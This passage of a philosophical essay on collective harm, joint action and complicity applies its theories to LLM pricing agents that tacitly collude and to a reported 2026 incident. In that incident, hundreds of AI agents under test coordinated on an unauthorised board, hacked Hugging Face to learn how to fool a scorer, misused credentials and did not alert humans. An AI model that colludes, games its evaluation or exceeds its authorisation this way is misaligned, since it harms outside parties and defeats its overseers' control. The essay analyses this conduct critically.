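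Appealing to rights rather than consequences doesn't avoid the problem either. Budolfson argues that if buying a chicken has no expected effect on how many chickens a farm rears, then by the same reasoning it has none on the farm's profits, so the customer neither adds to the harm nor benefits those who cause it. He proposes instead that the strength of the reason against an act depends on how essential harm is to the act. This might explain why buying factory-farmed meat seems worse than buying one of the many products that depend on oil from abusive companies, but it no longer explains the wrong by the purchase's effects.

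### One more load in the lake

Suppose a thousand factories use a lake that supplies water to a town of 10,000 people. If they all discharge their waste into the lake, the foul water costs the townspeople £1,000,000 a year. Carting away one factory's load costs £100. About half the factories are discharging, nobody knows how many more will, and one manager is deciding whether to add another load.

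If every load does the same damage, this one costs the town £1,000, or ten pence a person. The discharge is wrong under Parfit's 1988 view because £1,000 is more than the £100 it would cost to hold back, even though nobody would notice the loss of ten pence. If the damage levels off, so that one more load costs the town only £50, the same view permits the discharge. Under Parfit's 1984 principle, the discharge is wrong in both cases, provided the manager knows that the factories together do serious harm and do the most harm if they all discharge. This is a weakness, because the principle ignores the cost of holding back.

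Suppose instead that the damage comes in steps, and the town has to close a well at a cost of £50,000 after every fifty loads. A manager who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 50 chance of triggering a closure with one load, so the expected cost is again £1,000. On the expected-effects view, a manager with good evidence that the count is far from the next multiple of fifty may discharge. On Nefsky's helping account, both managers have a reason to hold back as long as more wells may close because too few factories hold back. The account leaves open whether that reason is worth £100.

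If the lake is already so polluted that nothing more can damage it, then on all of these views the effects of dumping one more load give a manager no reason to cart it away instead. But a manager can seldom be sure that the lake is that polluted. If there is more than a one in ten chance that the load would still do £1,000 of damage, the expected damage is more than the £100 cost of carting it away.

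## What makes the actions of several agents a joint action

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Searle argued in 1990 that the participants' intentions make an action joint, since their movements can be the same whether or not they are acting together. In one of his cases, people picnicking in a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In the other, dancers run to the shelter along the same paths as part of a performance. The picnickers may take care not to bump into one another, but each of them is just getting out of the rain, whereas the dancers are doing something together.

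The difference between acting jointly and acting separately matters morally. Suppose several acquaintances are rude to you in the same week. It would be much worse to discover that they had planned it together. One reason is that people who act together adjust to one another. Suppose two factories, A and B, each discharge waste into a lake at night for their own reasons. If A's pump breaks down, B does nothing, and less waste reaches the lake. If the managers are working together, B may lend A a pump. A joint harm is therefore often harder to prevent, and it is better evidence of what the participants were willing to do to the victim.

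An agreement can matter even when neither act makes a difference, as with the two men who agreed beforehand to shoot. The same is true when both factories discharge into the fragile lake.

### Intentions that fit together

Bratman tries to build joint action out of ordinary intentions, the kind a person has when planning a holiday. His theory is about small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, includes two people singing a duet but leaves out an orchestra with a conductor. Without its refinements, the theory says that two people share an intention to do something if:

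1. each intends that they do it;
2. each intends that they do it by way of both their intentions, and by way of plans that mesh;
3. all of this is common knowledge, so each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

They act jointly if these intentions then lead to the action, with each person responding to the other along the way.

Suppose the managers of the two factories agree to discharge waste at night, when no inspector is present. The first condition requires manager A to intend that both factories discharge. If she only wants to empty her own tank and expects B's waste to hide hers, she does not meet this condition, because she predicts that B's factory will discharge but does not intend it.

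The second condition requires A to intend that B discharges because he has decided to. If she has hacked into B's controls and plans to open his valve herself, she intends that both factories discharge, but B is not her partner. Their plans must also mesh, meaning that both can succeed. Two people who intend to paint a house together don't share an intention if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. The managers' plans would clash if both meant to use the same outfall pipe at two in the morning and neither was willing to change. They don't need to have settled the timetable yet, as long as each intends to work it out with the other. They also don't need the same motive. A may want to save money while B has a grudge against the angler, just as politicians from rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

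The third condition fails if each manager thought of the idea separately and guessed, without saying so, that the other is willing. An open agreement provides the common knowledge, though a nod across a table might also be enough.

The philosopher David Velleman raised a problem for the first condition. People can intend only what they think is up to them. If B has a say in whether both factories discharge, the outcome doesn't seem to be up to A, so A can't intend it. Bratman replies that we can intend things that depend on more than ourselves if we can reasonably predict the rest. Someone can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if the forecast is good. Similarly, A can intend that both factories discharge if she has good reason to expect B to do his part.

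Bratman's answer seems sufficient. A's forecast is good because B has made up his own mind, and she is relying on that, so she isn't treating him like the weather. Velleman's solution, in which each manager intends to discharge on condition that the other intends likewise, has a worse problem. If both intentions are conditional, neither manager has decided anything yet, and both can stay in bed without violating their intentions. In the course notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, Butterfill claims that no published objection to Bratman's theory has yet succeeded.

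### Claims on one another

If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack strides ahead so fast that she can't keep up, Sue is entitled to rebuke him, but a stranger who happened to be walking the same way would not be. Gilbert, in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, argues that any account of shared intention must explain obligations like Jack's to Sue. She holds that people share an intention to do something if and only if they have a joint commitment to intend "as a body" to do it. Everyone must openly express readiness to take on the commitment, and afterwards nobody can cancel it without the others' concurrence.

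On this view, if B goes to bed instead of opening his valve, A can complain that he has let her down. Bratman's three conditions don't give her grounds for this complaint.

Bratman thinks such claims usually exist but are not part of what joint action is. They come from a general moral principle, defended by T. M. Scanlon, that people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created. The principle creates no obligation when the project is wicked. Bratman imagines two men raiding a village, one of whom searches lazily for loot. They are raiding it together, even though the lazy one has no duty to search harder. Likewise, B has no duty to poison a lake.

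Gilbert answers that these obligations are not moral ones. Partners owe them to each other, and she thinks they exist even if one partner has coerced the other into joining. This protects her theory from the example, but it leaves B with an obligation that seems to have no weight, since he clearly ought to withdraw whatever A says. Gilbert can accept this and still say that B lets A down in a way that he doesn't let down a passer-by. There is some truth in that, because thieves do resent a partner who fails to turn up. Requiring A's consent before B can leave still seems too strong. Abraham Roth keeps the idea of a commitment to one's partner but suggests that either partner might be able to end it alone when circumstances change.

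Critics also find the account circular, because expressing readiness to one another already looks like a joint action. Gilbert can't answer this objection by defining joint commitment in other terms, because she treats it as a basic notion.

### An intention that begins with "we"

Searle rejects Bratman's whole approach. He thinks each dancer has a special kind of intention, a we-intention, such as "we are running to the shelter", and that her intention to run there herself derives from it. Searle denies that anyone can construct a we-intention from intentions of the form "I will do this".

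He argues for this with a case about business-school graduates who have all read Adam Smith. Each believes that pursuing his own interests is the best way to help humanity, so he sets out to do his part by being selfish and expects the others to do the same. An earlier account by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller seems to count this as joint action, because each graduate intends to do his part, believes that success is possible, and believes that the others believe it too. But the graduates are not cooperating, as they would be if they had made a pact on graduation day to help humanity in this way.

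The example is a counterexample to Tuomela and Miller's account, but Bratman's conditions can rule it out without a new kind of intention, because the graduates don't intend their plans to mesh and some of them expect to put others out of business.

The usual objection to Searle is that one person can have a we-intention with nobody else involved. I might lean on the back of your car, thinking that we are pushing it together, when you are only stretching your calves before a run. Searle accepts this, even if I am hallucinating you. He can say that intentions, like beliefs, can be based on a mistake. But if I can have a we-intention when we are not acting together, something else has to explain when we are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle offers no account of how the participants' intentions must relate. Two managers might each think "we are discharging tonight" while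 having incompatible plans for doing it. We would need conditions like Bratman's to exclude that case, and those conditions already seem to explain most of what makes an action joint.

### High prices without an agreement

Two sellers who agree to overcharge their customers act jointly on any of these views. But they may also end up with high prices without communicating, if each expects the other to match any price cut. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in simulated markets. The sellers used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. The programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

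Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the same kind of market. Customers choose between two similar products or buy neither, and each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first one sells this many units in a round:

*q*₁ = 100 × *e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + *e*^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

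The competitive price here is 1.473. At that price, neither seller could make more in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.925. The formula gives the following profits per round:

| Prices | First seller | Second seller |
|---|---|---|
| both charge 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| both charge 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| first charges 1.662, second charges 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

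A seller who undercuts the monopoly price gains about 7 in that round. If the other seller responds by dropping to the competitive price, the undercutter earns about 11 less in every round of the price war. So a seller who expects a war has reason to keep its price high. This hurts customers, who buy about 73 units a round instead of 94 and pay more for each.

In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, a separate GPT-4 agent set each seller's price for 300 rounds. It received both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and it wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers didn't give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers instructed them to maximise the user's long-run profit and tried two endings for the instruction, neither of which suggested colluding. In one, they told the agent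 not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales.

They ran each version 21 times. Over the last 50 rounds, both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The version about profitability led to much higher prices, some even above the monopoly price, and to combined profits close to a monopolist's.

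The agents' plans to avoid price wars explain part of this. Of the 88,419 sentences in those plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned runs to an early round and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The notes therefore influence prices, but these effects are small compared with the gap of about 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

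The agents also punished each other only mildly. Under the profitability instruction, an agent's next price moved by about a tenth of any change in its rival's price, and under the other instruction by about a fiftieth. If we accept the higher figure and allow for prices carrying over from round to round, a seller who permanently cut its price from 1.925 to 1.662 would have brought its rival down only to about 1.87. The seller would still have earned about 39 a round, more than by keeping its price high. We can't infer from an average over ordinary rounds how an agent would respond to a sudden deep cut. Still, the agents may have feared price wars that their rivals wouldn't have started.

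These results come from an old model, but Fish and colleagues report that they also hold for GPT-5.2. In a replication with DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra (2026, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*) found a weaker effect. With the profitability instruction, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the undercutting instruction, the average price was below the competitive level. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but its size depends a lot on the model.

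Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol retailing by Assad and others as evidence for the concern about pricing algorithms. They also cite a finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but a firm's markup could also grow because it had learned more about its customers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports the case for these algorithms. Some evidence suggests they make rents respond faster to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. Some theoretical models also suggest that better forecasts tempt members of a cartel to cheat on it when they expect high demand.

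### Whether the wrong is in the agreement or the effect

The pricing agents do not meet Bratman's conditions for acting jointly. Each aims to increase its own user's profit and keeps its price up because it expects a cut to provoke its rival, so it treats the rival as an obstacle. The agents also lack common knowledge, since neither can read the other's notes. They do not meet Gilbert's standard either, because neither has expressed readiness for a joint commitment, and if one seller cut its price, its rival would have no grounds to complain of a broken commitment. Anyone who doubts that these programs have intentions has a simpler reason to conclude that they are not acting jointly.

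The LLM agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) meet part of what Bratman requires for joint action, because they respond to each other. They act as sellers who decide how much of several goods to supply, and they divided the market between them.

The sellers' choices fit together, but this doesn't establish that either seller intended them to. The sellers are like the commuters who jam a lift without planning to, except that the sellers are watching each other.

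Some accounts of joint action include too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden pointed out that Tuomela and Miller's analysis makes every Nash equilibrium a shared activity. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Two sellers charging the competitive price are in one, so the analysis would treat ordinary price competition as joint action.

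Communication would change this conclusion. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. This is much closer to an agreement, because agents can use messages both to establish common knowledge and to express their readiness.

Both the agreement and the effect on customers seem to contribute to what is wrong with a cartel. The silent sellers made no agreement, but their customers pay the same prices as a cartel's, and they seem to have done something wrong, though not as wrong as what a cartel does. Two sellers who agree on the monopoly price and then both secretly undercut it may leave their customers no worse off, but they still deserve blame for what they agreed to do. A village baker without a rival may also charge a monopoly price, but few people would call that collusion.

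The customers' complaint seems to be that they could normally expect two sellers to compete for them. If we take the competitive price as the default, the silent sellers harm their customers, and either could have reduced the harm by cutting its price. This is true whether or not the sellers agreed to anything. If they did agree, they also meant to deprive customers of competition, which matters for blame. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it would collude, is reassured by the answer, and lets it set prices in good faith. The merchant's customers may pay as much as a cartel's customers, but the merchant didn't intend to deprive them of competition.

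Remedies can also target the overpricing itself. Garra found that a warning in the instructions reduced overpricing but did not end it. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a randomised third seller had the strongest effect. A regulator could try either of the last two remedies without proving an agreement, though setting damages requires estimating the competitive price.

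### When a group behaves like one agent

Someone who wants to prevent a harm may care less about what the agents intend than about how they will respond to interference. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based on such responses. A group counts as a collective agent if a model that replaces it with one rational agent correctly predicts what the group does, including after someone changes its circumstances.

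The test uses causal games, which are causal models that include each agent's rule for choosing. An agent, in this sense, is a rule that responds rationally to its circumstances, given some goal. Usually this means a best response, the choice with the highest expected value given everyone else's rules. To test a group, we write a simpler model in which one decision replaces several. We also need a translation τ, which turns outcomes in the full model into outcomes in the simple one, and a translation ω, which does the same for interventions. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention *y* that ω covers:

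P(τ(*V*) in the full model after *y*) = P(*V*\* in the simple model after ω(*y*))

Here *V* stands for the variables of the full model and *V*\* for those of the simple one. We must get the same probabilities whether we intervene in the full model and then simplify the result, or simplify the intervention and apply it to the simple model. If the single decision in the simple model is also rational for some goal, the group is a collective agent with that goal. Any behaviour is rational for a goal that values all outcomes equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances.

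Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic tries to predict the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the best prediction. Neither is trying to maximise the reward itself. Suppose a reward has a 20% chance in state 0 and a 90% chance in state 1. One action leads to state 1 with a 30% chance and the other with a 60% chance. An accurate critic then gives the two actions these scores:

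- 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41
- 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62

The actor takes the second action, as a single agent seeking the reward would. If we swap the two states' rewards, the scores become 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor switches to the first action, again as a single agent would. The pair acts like a single agent whatever the probabilities are, so it is a collective agent whose goal is the reward, although neither part has that goal.

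They also simulated five countries in which 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute, and tested whether treating each country as one agent would predict the effects of changing the citizens' preferences. When countries adopted the median vote, treating them as agents reduced the prediction error by 88.6% compared with assuming that nothing would change. When a random citizen decided for each country, treating them as agents made the predictions 9.3% worse. By this test, a country can be more or less like an agent, depending on how it turns its citizens' votes into a decision.

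The test can exclude some groups in advance. Suppose two factories have valves that open on fixed timers. The factories may discharge at the same moment every night, but the timers don't respond to anything. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the translation, no strong abstraction can turn such parts into a non-trivial agent. An abstraction is strong if every intervention in the simple model has a counterpart in the full one.

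Sharing a goal isn't enough for two agents to pass the test. In one example, which has the same structure as the case of Whiff and Poof, the outcome is worth 2 to both agents if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. Two agents who best respond to each other may both settle on 0, but a single agent choosing for both never would. The pair does pass if each agent chooses as though the other will adapt to it, so the result depends on which standard of rationality the agents follow.

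More seriously, the test can count people as one agent when they are not acting together. The picnickers in the park seem to pass it. If the shelter has room for everyone, and each person runs exactly when it rains, the crowd behaves like a single agent who wants everybody to stay dry, and would still do so if we changed the weather. So passing the test is not sufficient for joint action, and can't by itself justify the judgements we make about people who plan something together. This doesn't make the proposal mistaken, since it is about prediction and doesn't require the members to intend anything as a group.

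For the pricing agents, the test would be whether they behave like a monopolist who owns both firms. Near-monopoly profits in one market aren't enough to show this. Researchers would have to change the costs or the demand and check whether prices moved as a monopolist's would. There is already some evidence against a close match, since a profit-maximising monopolist would charge 1.925 under either version of the instructions, and the agents' prices depended heavily on the wording. The models that Jørgensen and colleagues use also describe agents whose strategies have settled into an equilibrium, while the pricing agents rewrite their plans every round.

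## Taking part in a joint wrong

Suppose the managers of the two factories agree to discharge their waste into the fragile lake, where one load is enough to kill the fish, and both do so. On one view, each manager is responsible only for what her own load did, which may be nothing, since the fish would have died without it. On another, each is responsible for all the dead fish, because the two managers killed them together. On a third, each is responsible for having taken part, whatever her load did. The choice between these views matters most for people less directly involved, such as an accountant who hid the savings or a neighbour who heard the pumps and said nothing.

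### Intending to do one's part

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that taking part in a joint wrong matters morally. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Hundreds of aircraft took part, and the city was already burning when many of the crews arrived. If any one crew had stayed at home, the firestorm would have been much the same. Kutz nevertheless holds each airman accountable for the deaths.

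Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, sets out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People are accountable for their actions and for the consequences, intended or not.
2. A joint action belongs to everyone who takes part in it.
3. Someone takes part by acting with the intention of doing his part in a project that the others understand in much the same way.
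4. So each participant is accountable for the consequences of the joint action, even if his own part made no difference.

The third step requires less of the participants than Bratman's account of shared intention does. An airman need not intend the whole raid to succeed, as long as he intends to do his job in it. The argument depends mostly on the second step. Kutz calls each participant an "inclusive" author, meaning that the participant can truly say "we did it" even if he can't say "I did it".

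Kutz supports this step with a case about a picnic. While you fetch the drinks from the car, your friend spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins it. You did nothing careless, but the two of you were picnicking together, and Kutz thinks you owe the gardener some response, such as an apology or help with the cost. You owe less than your friend does, but more than a passer-by does.

The example is persuasive in showing that you owe an apology. But as Nefsky points out, you did nothing wrong in it, so it doesn't show that an airman acted wrongly by joining the raid. Kutz's defender can answer that you had no reason to expect a ruined flower bed, whereas the airman knew what the raid was for. The airman can reply that he also knew his joining would make no difference. Nefsky expects people's intuitions to differ here. She adds that an airman who stays home only to avoid owing anyone a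 response has a reason that concerns himself, but we were looking for one that concerns the people in Dresden.

### An act's place in a harmful set

There may be a way to object to the late crews without giving any weight to membership. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, is replying to a reading of Parfit and not to Kutz, but his distinction applies here. He separates three ways in which an act can be connected to a harm that several people cause:

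- the act makes a difference to how much harm occurs;
- the act has some other causal connection to the harm;
- the act is connected only to the other people's acts.

A bomber crew that arrived late over Dresden did more than merely participate in the raid. Its bombs fell on a city full of people and were capable of killing them, even if the fire would have killed the same people anyway. We count the crew among those who destroyed Dresden because of what its bombs could do. We can therefore say that its act was wrong as one of a set of acts that together caused harm, and still deny that belonging to a group has any moral weight of its own.

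It is hard to say what the other causal connection is. Petersson considers the philosopher David Lewis's suggestion that an act causes an event if, without the act, the event would have happened differently or at another time. A late bomb probably did change how some street burned, so it would count as a cause. But a breeze that slightly bends a bullet's path also changes how the victim dies, and nobody would say the breeze killed the victim. The suggestion also fails for the two men who shoot at the same moment, if either bullet alone would have killed the victim in the same way. Petersson relies instead on an act's tendency to cause the harm in the particular case. This fits both shooters, though it is harder to say what a tendency is when the act makes no difference to what happens.

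Petersson claims only that Parfit's cases give us no reason to think mere participation matters, not that it never does. To test whether it matters, we need a different case. Suppose a bomb aimer releases his load over Dresden, but somebody has mistakenly loaded the aircraft with dummy bombs. His act has no tendency to kill anyone. His intention is enough to explain why he seems as bad as the other airmen. But it doesn't explain why, after the war, he might owe the survivors more than a man whose own planned raid never took off. If he does owe them more, the most likely reason is that he took part in the raid that burned their city. Participation then seems to matter somewhat, but more to what people owe afterwards than to whether their acts were wrong.

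### Contributing without sharing the aim

Kutz's condition leaves out many people who contribute to harm. Drivers damage the climate without intending to do their part in any project to damage it, and Kutz treats such harms as a separate, "unstructured" kind. Nefsky suggests that Kutz's view might still give drivers a reason to act, because they could join a project to prevent the damage. That would explain why they should join, but not why they should answer for what they have already emitted.

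The omission is more serious when the contributor knows whom she is helping. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies fed refugees in camps in Zaire that the killers largely controlled, and the killers took some of the supplies. The aid workers did not intend to do their part in the killers' plans. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin discuss the camps in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) and argue that knowingly contributing to a wrong can make someone complicit without any shared aim. They don't conclude that the agencies should have left. On their view, complicity always counts against an act but can be outweighed by a good such as feeding hungry people.

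Lepora and Goodin assess an accomplice by four factors: how bad the main wrong is, how much her act contributed to it or could be expected to, how much she knew and how freely she acted, and how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. A small contribution to a massacre can therefore be worse than a large contribution to a theft. She can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoers' purpose, though sharing it makes her complicity worse. But she must have had some knowledge, or at least have failed to find out what she should have known.

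The following crime involves five people. Ada wants to ruin the angler and works out how to empty a tanker of poison into his lake. Ben wants the same thing, agrees to her plan and opens the valve. Cleo sells them the key to the gate, knowing what it is for but caring only about the money. Dan has no part in the plan, but he hates the angler too and tells Ben that the man deserves it. Eve, a passer-by, sees the tanker, understands what is happening and goes home.

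| | Role | Contribution | Knowledge | Shares the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | planner | large | full | yes |
| Ben | co-principal | large | full | yes |
| Cleo | contributor | depends on whether they needed the key | full | no |
| Dan | encourager | depends on whether Ben was wavering | full | yes |
| Eve | bystander | none, unless silence counts | once she sees the tanker | no |

The wrong is equally bad for all five, so any difference in their responsibility must come from the other factors. Ada and Ben are each fully responsible for the crime. Ada was at home when the fish died, but the poisoning was her project, and Ben's willingness to carry it out does not reduce her responsibility.

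Cleo and Dan are harder to compare. On Kutz's view, Dan may be a participant if he meant his remark to encourage the crime, while Cleo may not be, because she was only selling a key. That seems backwards if Ben had already made up his mind and the gate was the only way in. Lepora and Goodin's factors give a more sensible result, since Cleo knowingly supplied something essential. If Ada could easily have cut the fence, the difference between Cleo and Dan is smaller, and reasonable people may disagree about which of them is worse.

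Eve took no part, so she can be blamed at most for failing to act, though she could easily have called the police. If she had been the night guard and Ada had paid her to look away, her silence would have been a contribution, like Cleo's key. The mechanic who serviced the tanker that morning may have contributed more than anyone except Ada and Ben, but he isn't complicit, because he didn't know what they were going to do with it.

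### Defence against people who each do a little

The discussion so far concerns what people are responsible for after a wrong. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan asks what force is permissible beforehand, against someone who is about to inflict a tiny harm on each of many people. Part of the question is whether that person is liable to defensive force, meaning that he has lost his usual right against it through his own conduct.

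McMahan adapts the Harmless Torturers so that each shock causes a pain the victim can barely feel. It lasts eight hours, and a thousand such pains at once are agony. He compares four groups of a thousand people:

| | What each person inflicts | What each victim suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Torturers | 1,000 pains on one victim | 1,000 pains |
| Harmless Torturers | 1 pain on each of 1,000 victims | 1,000 pains |
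| Contributors | 2 pains on each of 500 victims | 500 pains |
| Inflictors | 1 pain on each of 1,000 victims | 1 pain |

Everyone in the table inflicts a thousand small pains in total. But each Inflictor has different victims, so a million people suffer a faint annoyance and nobody suffers agony. McMahan thinks that a Harmless Torturer acts as wrongly as a Traditional one and that an Inflictor acts much less wrongly, even if she has five thousand victims. He is less sure about the Contributors, but is inclined to think them slightly less bad than the Harmless Torturers. He explains these verdicts by the size of the harm to which each person contributes, since a Harmless Torturer adds to somebody's agony and an Inflictor does not.

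McMahan denies that working together affects how wrong the act is. He thinks the Inflictors could be a well-drilled team without being as bad as torturers. Like Parfit in the story of the torturer's nephew, he also thinks it makes no difference whether the rest of a victim's pain comes from other torturers or from nature, for instance from 999 insect bites. This is a strong case against the idea that a small contribution is seriously wrong only when it is part of a joint action. But it does not show that colleagues never matter, because a member of a team of torturers may well owe the victims something for the other members' shocks, whereas someone who adds one more pain to the insect bites owes them nothing for the bites.

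What a defender may do to an attacker depends on both how wrong the attack is and what the defender's force would achieve. Killing one Traditional Torturer saves one person from eight hours of agony, whereas killing one Harmless Torturer leaves a thousand people in agony, each with 999 pains instead of 1,000. The total pain prevented is the same, but no victim would notice much improvement, so it is hard to justify even breaking a Harmless Torturer's arm.

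A defender who reasoned like this about each torturer in turn could never stop any of them, although stopping them all would save a thousand people from torture. It seems better to judge the force she uses on one torturer as part of a defence that has a real chance of stopping enough of the others. If she can stop only one, the case for serious force is much weaker, however guilty he is. Even stopping all the Inflictors would spare each victim only a faint annoyance, so killing them seems unjustifiable. McMahan notes that some philosophers think collaboration is essential to deciding what may be done to a Harmless Torturer. A more practical reason to consider it is that collaborators may replace a member the defender stops.

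### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws when agents in the test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a separate run of a model with its own task, and OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. The research organisation METR examined the records with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

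Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the way the instructions required. They believed that an automated scorer would examine how they had reached their answers, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. METR classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The reasons included information about the scorer or access to it for 97 agents, direct assignments or the division of labour for 25, and helping other agents for 21. METR used AI agents to make these classifications and did not have time to check them closely.

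The agents divided the work among themselves. One long-running agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it assigned often passed parts of the work to others. It focused mainly on deceiving the scorer. Other agents led the attack itself, including two called JAN183411 and LILY, which assigned agents to different "lanes". The agents also used words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with one another. Unlike the pricing agents that never communicated, they had open messages, divided tasks and some willingness to adjust to one another, so they are a good candidate for joint action if software can act jointly.

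Most of the roughly 500 agents that used the board without joining the attack cannot have been refusing. METR counted 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. More than 90% of them joined, so at most 53 did not.

The clearest refusals were on ethical grounds. METR found one agent that stayed out entirely because it judged the activity malicious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes another agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and one that wrote, "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Another declined because the attack was both unethical and off-task. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

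Other agents objected to a tactic but continued the attack. One refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. Another asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and a third vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. The third agent was apparently the one whose discoveries had made the attack possible.

Many participants knew they were exceeding their instructions. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. By Lepora and Goodin's factors, the second agent contributed much more than Dan did over his drink, because its message seems to have ended the first agent's hesitation.

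METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. An agent that refused and kept quiet was in Eve's position, but if it had already posted something useful to the attackers, it had also contributed.

### Copies of one model

About 95% of the attackers were runs of a single internal research model, and the rest were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. Complicity normally involves one agent helping with or joining in another agent's wrong. If all the runs of a model are one agent working in many places at once, none of them can be another's accomplice.

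The records better support treating each run as an agent. The runs had separate tasks and memories, and some refused what others were doing. One complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after cases of mistaken identity. Agents also recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruit's own task but help the rest. One recruit hesitated because it had a large budget left, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Such a sacrifice makes sense only if each run has something of its own to lose.

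On Kutz's account, one run is not accountable for what another does merely because both came from the same model. A run that refused to join had no intention of doing its part. METR quotes OpenAI as saying that it deactivated the model after the incident. If the runs were moral agents, the ones that refused could complain that OpenAI treated them like the ones that joined.

But copies of a model are worse than people at checking one another. If several hundred people with different backgrounds think a plan is acceptable, their agreement is some evidence that it is. Copies have had the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so an agent that looks to its copies for permission gets much weaker evidence from their agreement.

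### The developer

None of this requires the runs to be moral agents. If they are not, they did nothing blameworthy, and OpenAI cannot strictly have been their accomplice, because there was no other wrongdoer to help. OpenAI would have to answer for its own conduct, just as someone who sends a small child to steal is a thief rather than the child's accomplice. But that person intends the theft, and there is no sign that OpenAI intended the attack, so the complaint against it must be that it was careless.

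Lepora and Goodin's questions about contribution and knowledge are still useful here. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that it ran the tests with some safeguards disabled to measure what the models could do. It also found that training had, in rare cases, rewarded improvised collaboration between agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it did not use that monitoring on these tests.

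OpenAI's knowledge of earlier problems is more damaging. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed activity on an earlier message board and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test in which agents were using such a board. OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, the company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack began within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this history as a failure to act on several warnings. Although the warnings did not predict an attack on Hugging Face, they showed that the agents lacked the isolation on which the safety of the tests depended.

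If the runs are moral agents, OpenAI also contributed to a wrong that others committed. Like Cleo, it supplied the means without sharing the aim, though it knew much less than she did about what would follow. Under Kutz's condition, OpenAI would not count as a participant in the attack, because it did not intend to do its part in one.

His picnic is more relevant to OpenAI's employees, who were running the tests together. A researcher who worked carefully on them may owe Hugging Face help or an apology for what colleagues overlooked, even if the researcher was not at fault. It is harder to decide whether any particular employee deserves blame. The team that saw the board in May, the staff who let the test continue in June and the people who restarted testing in July may each have had only part of the information. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know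 how significant the agents' messages were.

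## Harms for which no individual is to blame

If each team at OpenAI had only part of the information about the agents' message board, perhaps nobody there deserves blame for the attack on Hugging Face. Philosophers call a case like this a responsibility gap or responsibility void, meaning a wrongful or harmful outcome for which no individual meets the conditions for blame.

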